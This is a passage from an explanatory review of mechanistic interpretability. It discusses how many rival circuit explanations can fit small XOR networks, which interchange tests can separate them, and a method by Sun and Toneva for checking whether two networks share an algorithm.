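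*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on this benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out parts whose contribution was unstable both helped to find circuits. Nonlinear methods were substantially better at finding variables. But a more flexible method can fit more descriptions to the same activations, so several different descriptions might pass these tests.

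### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations for a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. The explanations were made of logic gates, such as AND, which is true when both inputs are true, and OR, which is true when at least one is.

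The researchers first ran every possible part of the network on its own. Eighty-five different circuits computed XOR perfectly, and each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, or 45,543 in total. The researchers then started from two logical formulas for XOR and searched the network for units that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps. Both formulas passed the interchange test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

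Networks A and B from the earlier XOR example show how two circuits can both pass. A larger network could contain both, add their outputs and count any total above ½ as 1. Its totals for the four XOR inputs would be 0, 2, 2 and 0. Deleting either half would change them to 0, 1, 1 and 0, which leaves every answer the same. Two researchers could therefore each find a circuit that makes no errors, but one could report that the network adds its inputs and subtracts twice the excess over 1, and the other that it measures the distance between its inputs.

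A single circuit can also have several readings, because the function we assign to a unit depends on which of its values we count as true. On the four XOR inputs, the first hidden unit of network A has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. It computes OR if we count any value above 0 as true, and AND if we count only values above 1. Only the OR reading is consistent with the network's output, because the second hidden unit already computes AND, and two copies of AND aren't enough to determine XOR. Networks with more units leave more combinations of readings open.

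When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from formulas. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Language models are far larger and do far more tasks, so we can't tell from these results which effect would be stronger in them. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

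These counts probably exaggerate the problem for the best existing work. XOR has only four inputs, and an explanation made of true and false values doesn't have to predict exact activations. The explanation of the modular addition network had to fit 12,769 pairs of numbers, and it also predicted which ten directions the weights would use. Far fewer rival explanations could pass both tests, though nobody has shown there are none.

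### Tests that rival explanations can fail

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that having several correct explanations isn't a problem. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could likewise use any explanation that works.

This reply is convincing only when the explanations also make the same predictions for untested cases. Networks A and B, for example, give the same outputs for the four XOR inputs but different outputs for the inputs in between. But when explanations differ like this, an experiment can distinguish between them.

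The combined network also shows that a stricter test can help. In this test, A's half receives the input (0, 0), and B's half is given the activations it would have for (0, 1). The total is 0 + 1 = 1, so the network outputs 1. If only A's half mattered, the output would be 0. The same test with the halves exchanged rules out the explanation based only on B. The correct explanation, that the network does both calculations and adds the results, passes both tests.

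Méloux and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, which require researchers to account for the whole network and justify whatever they leave out. They don't think choosing the simplest explanation is enough, because having one extra unit is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation. Their results therefore count against claims based on a single test, but not against the attempt to recover algorithms.

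*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, the more recent paper that scores explanations by their length, makes the criteria more exact. It requires an explanation to cover each part of the model separately, and someone should be able to reconstruct what a part does from its description. Calling a component "a mathematical function" would be true but would fail this test. Researchers can check the reconstruction on ordinary inputs or on activations they have deliberately altered. Using altered activations tests whether the explanation gets causes right. These rules would eliminate many vague or partial explanations, but two detailed ones could still be equally short.

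*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* includes falsifiability in its definition of a mechanistic explanation, meaning that some possible result would show the explanation to be wrong. It adds that the tests researchers run may provide much too little evidence that an explanation matches a model's internal steps.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way, without identifying what that way is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task. They check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if the network's own variants are always closer, and near 1 if they are closer only about half the time, in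 which case the two networks probably share an algorithm.

They tested this on networks whose programs they had written. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. With 100 variants of each program, the average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score therefore separated sorting from counting and also reflected smaller differences among the sorting programs.

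Sun and Toneva then compared trained language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models and Pythia models use different circuits for this task. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected. If the method proves reliable, researchers could explain a small model in detail and then check whether the explanation also applies to a large one. But to make variants of the trained models, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts didn't matter, and they relied on the circuits that earlier researchers had mapped. Mistakes in those maps could therefore affect the scores.
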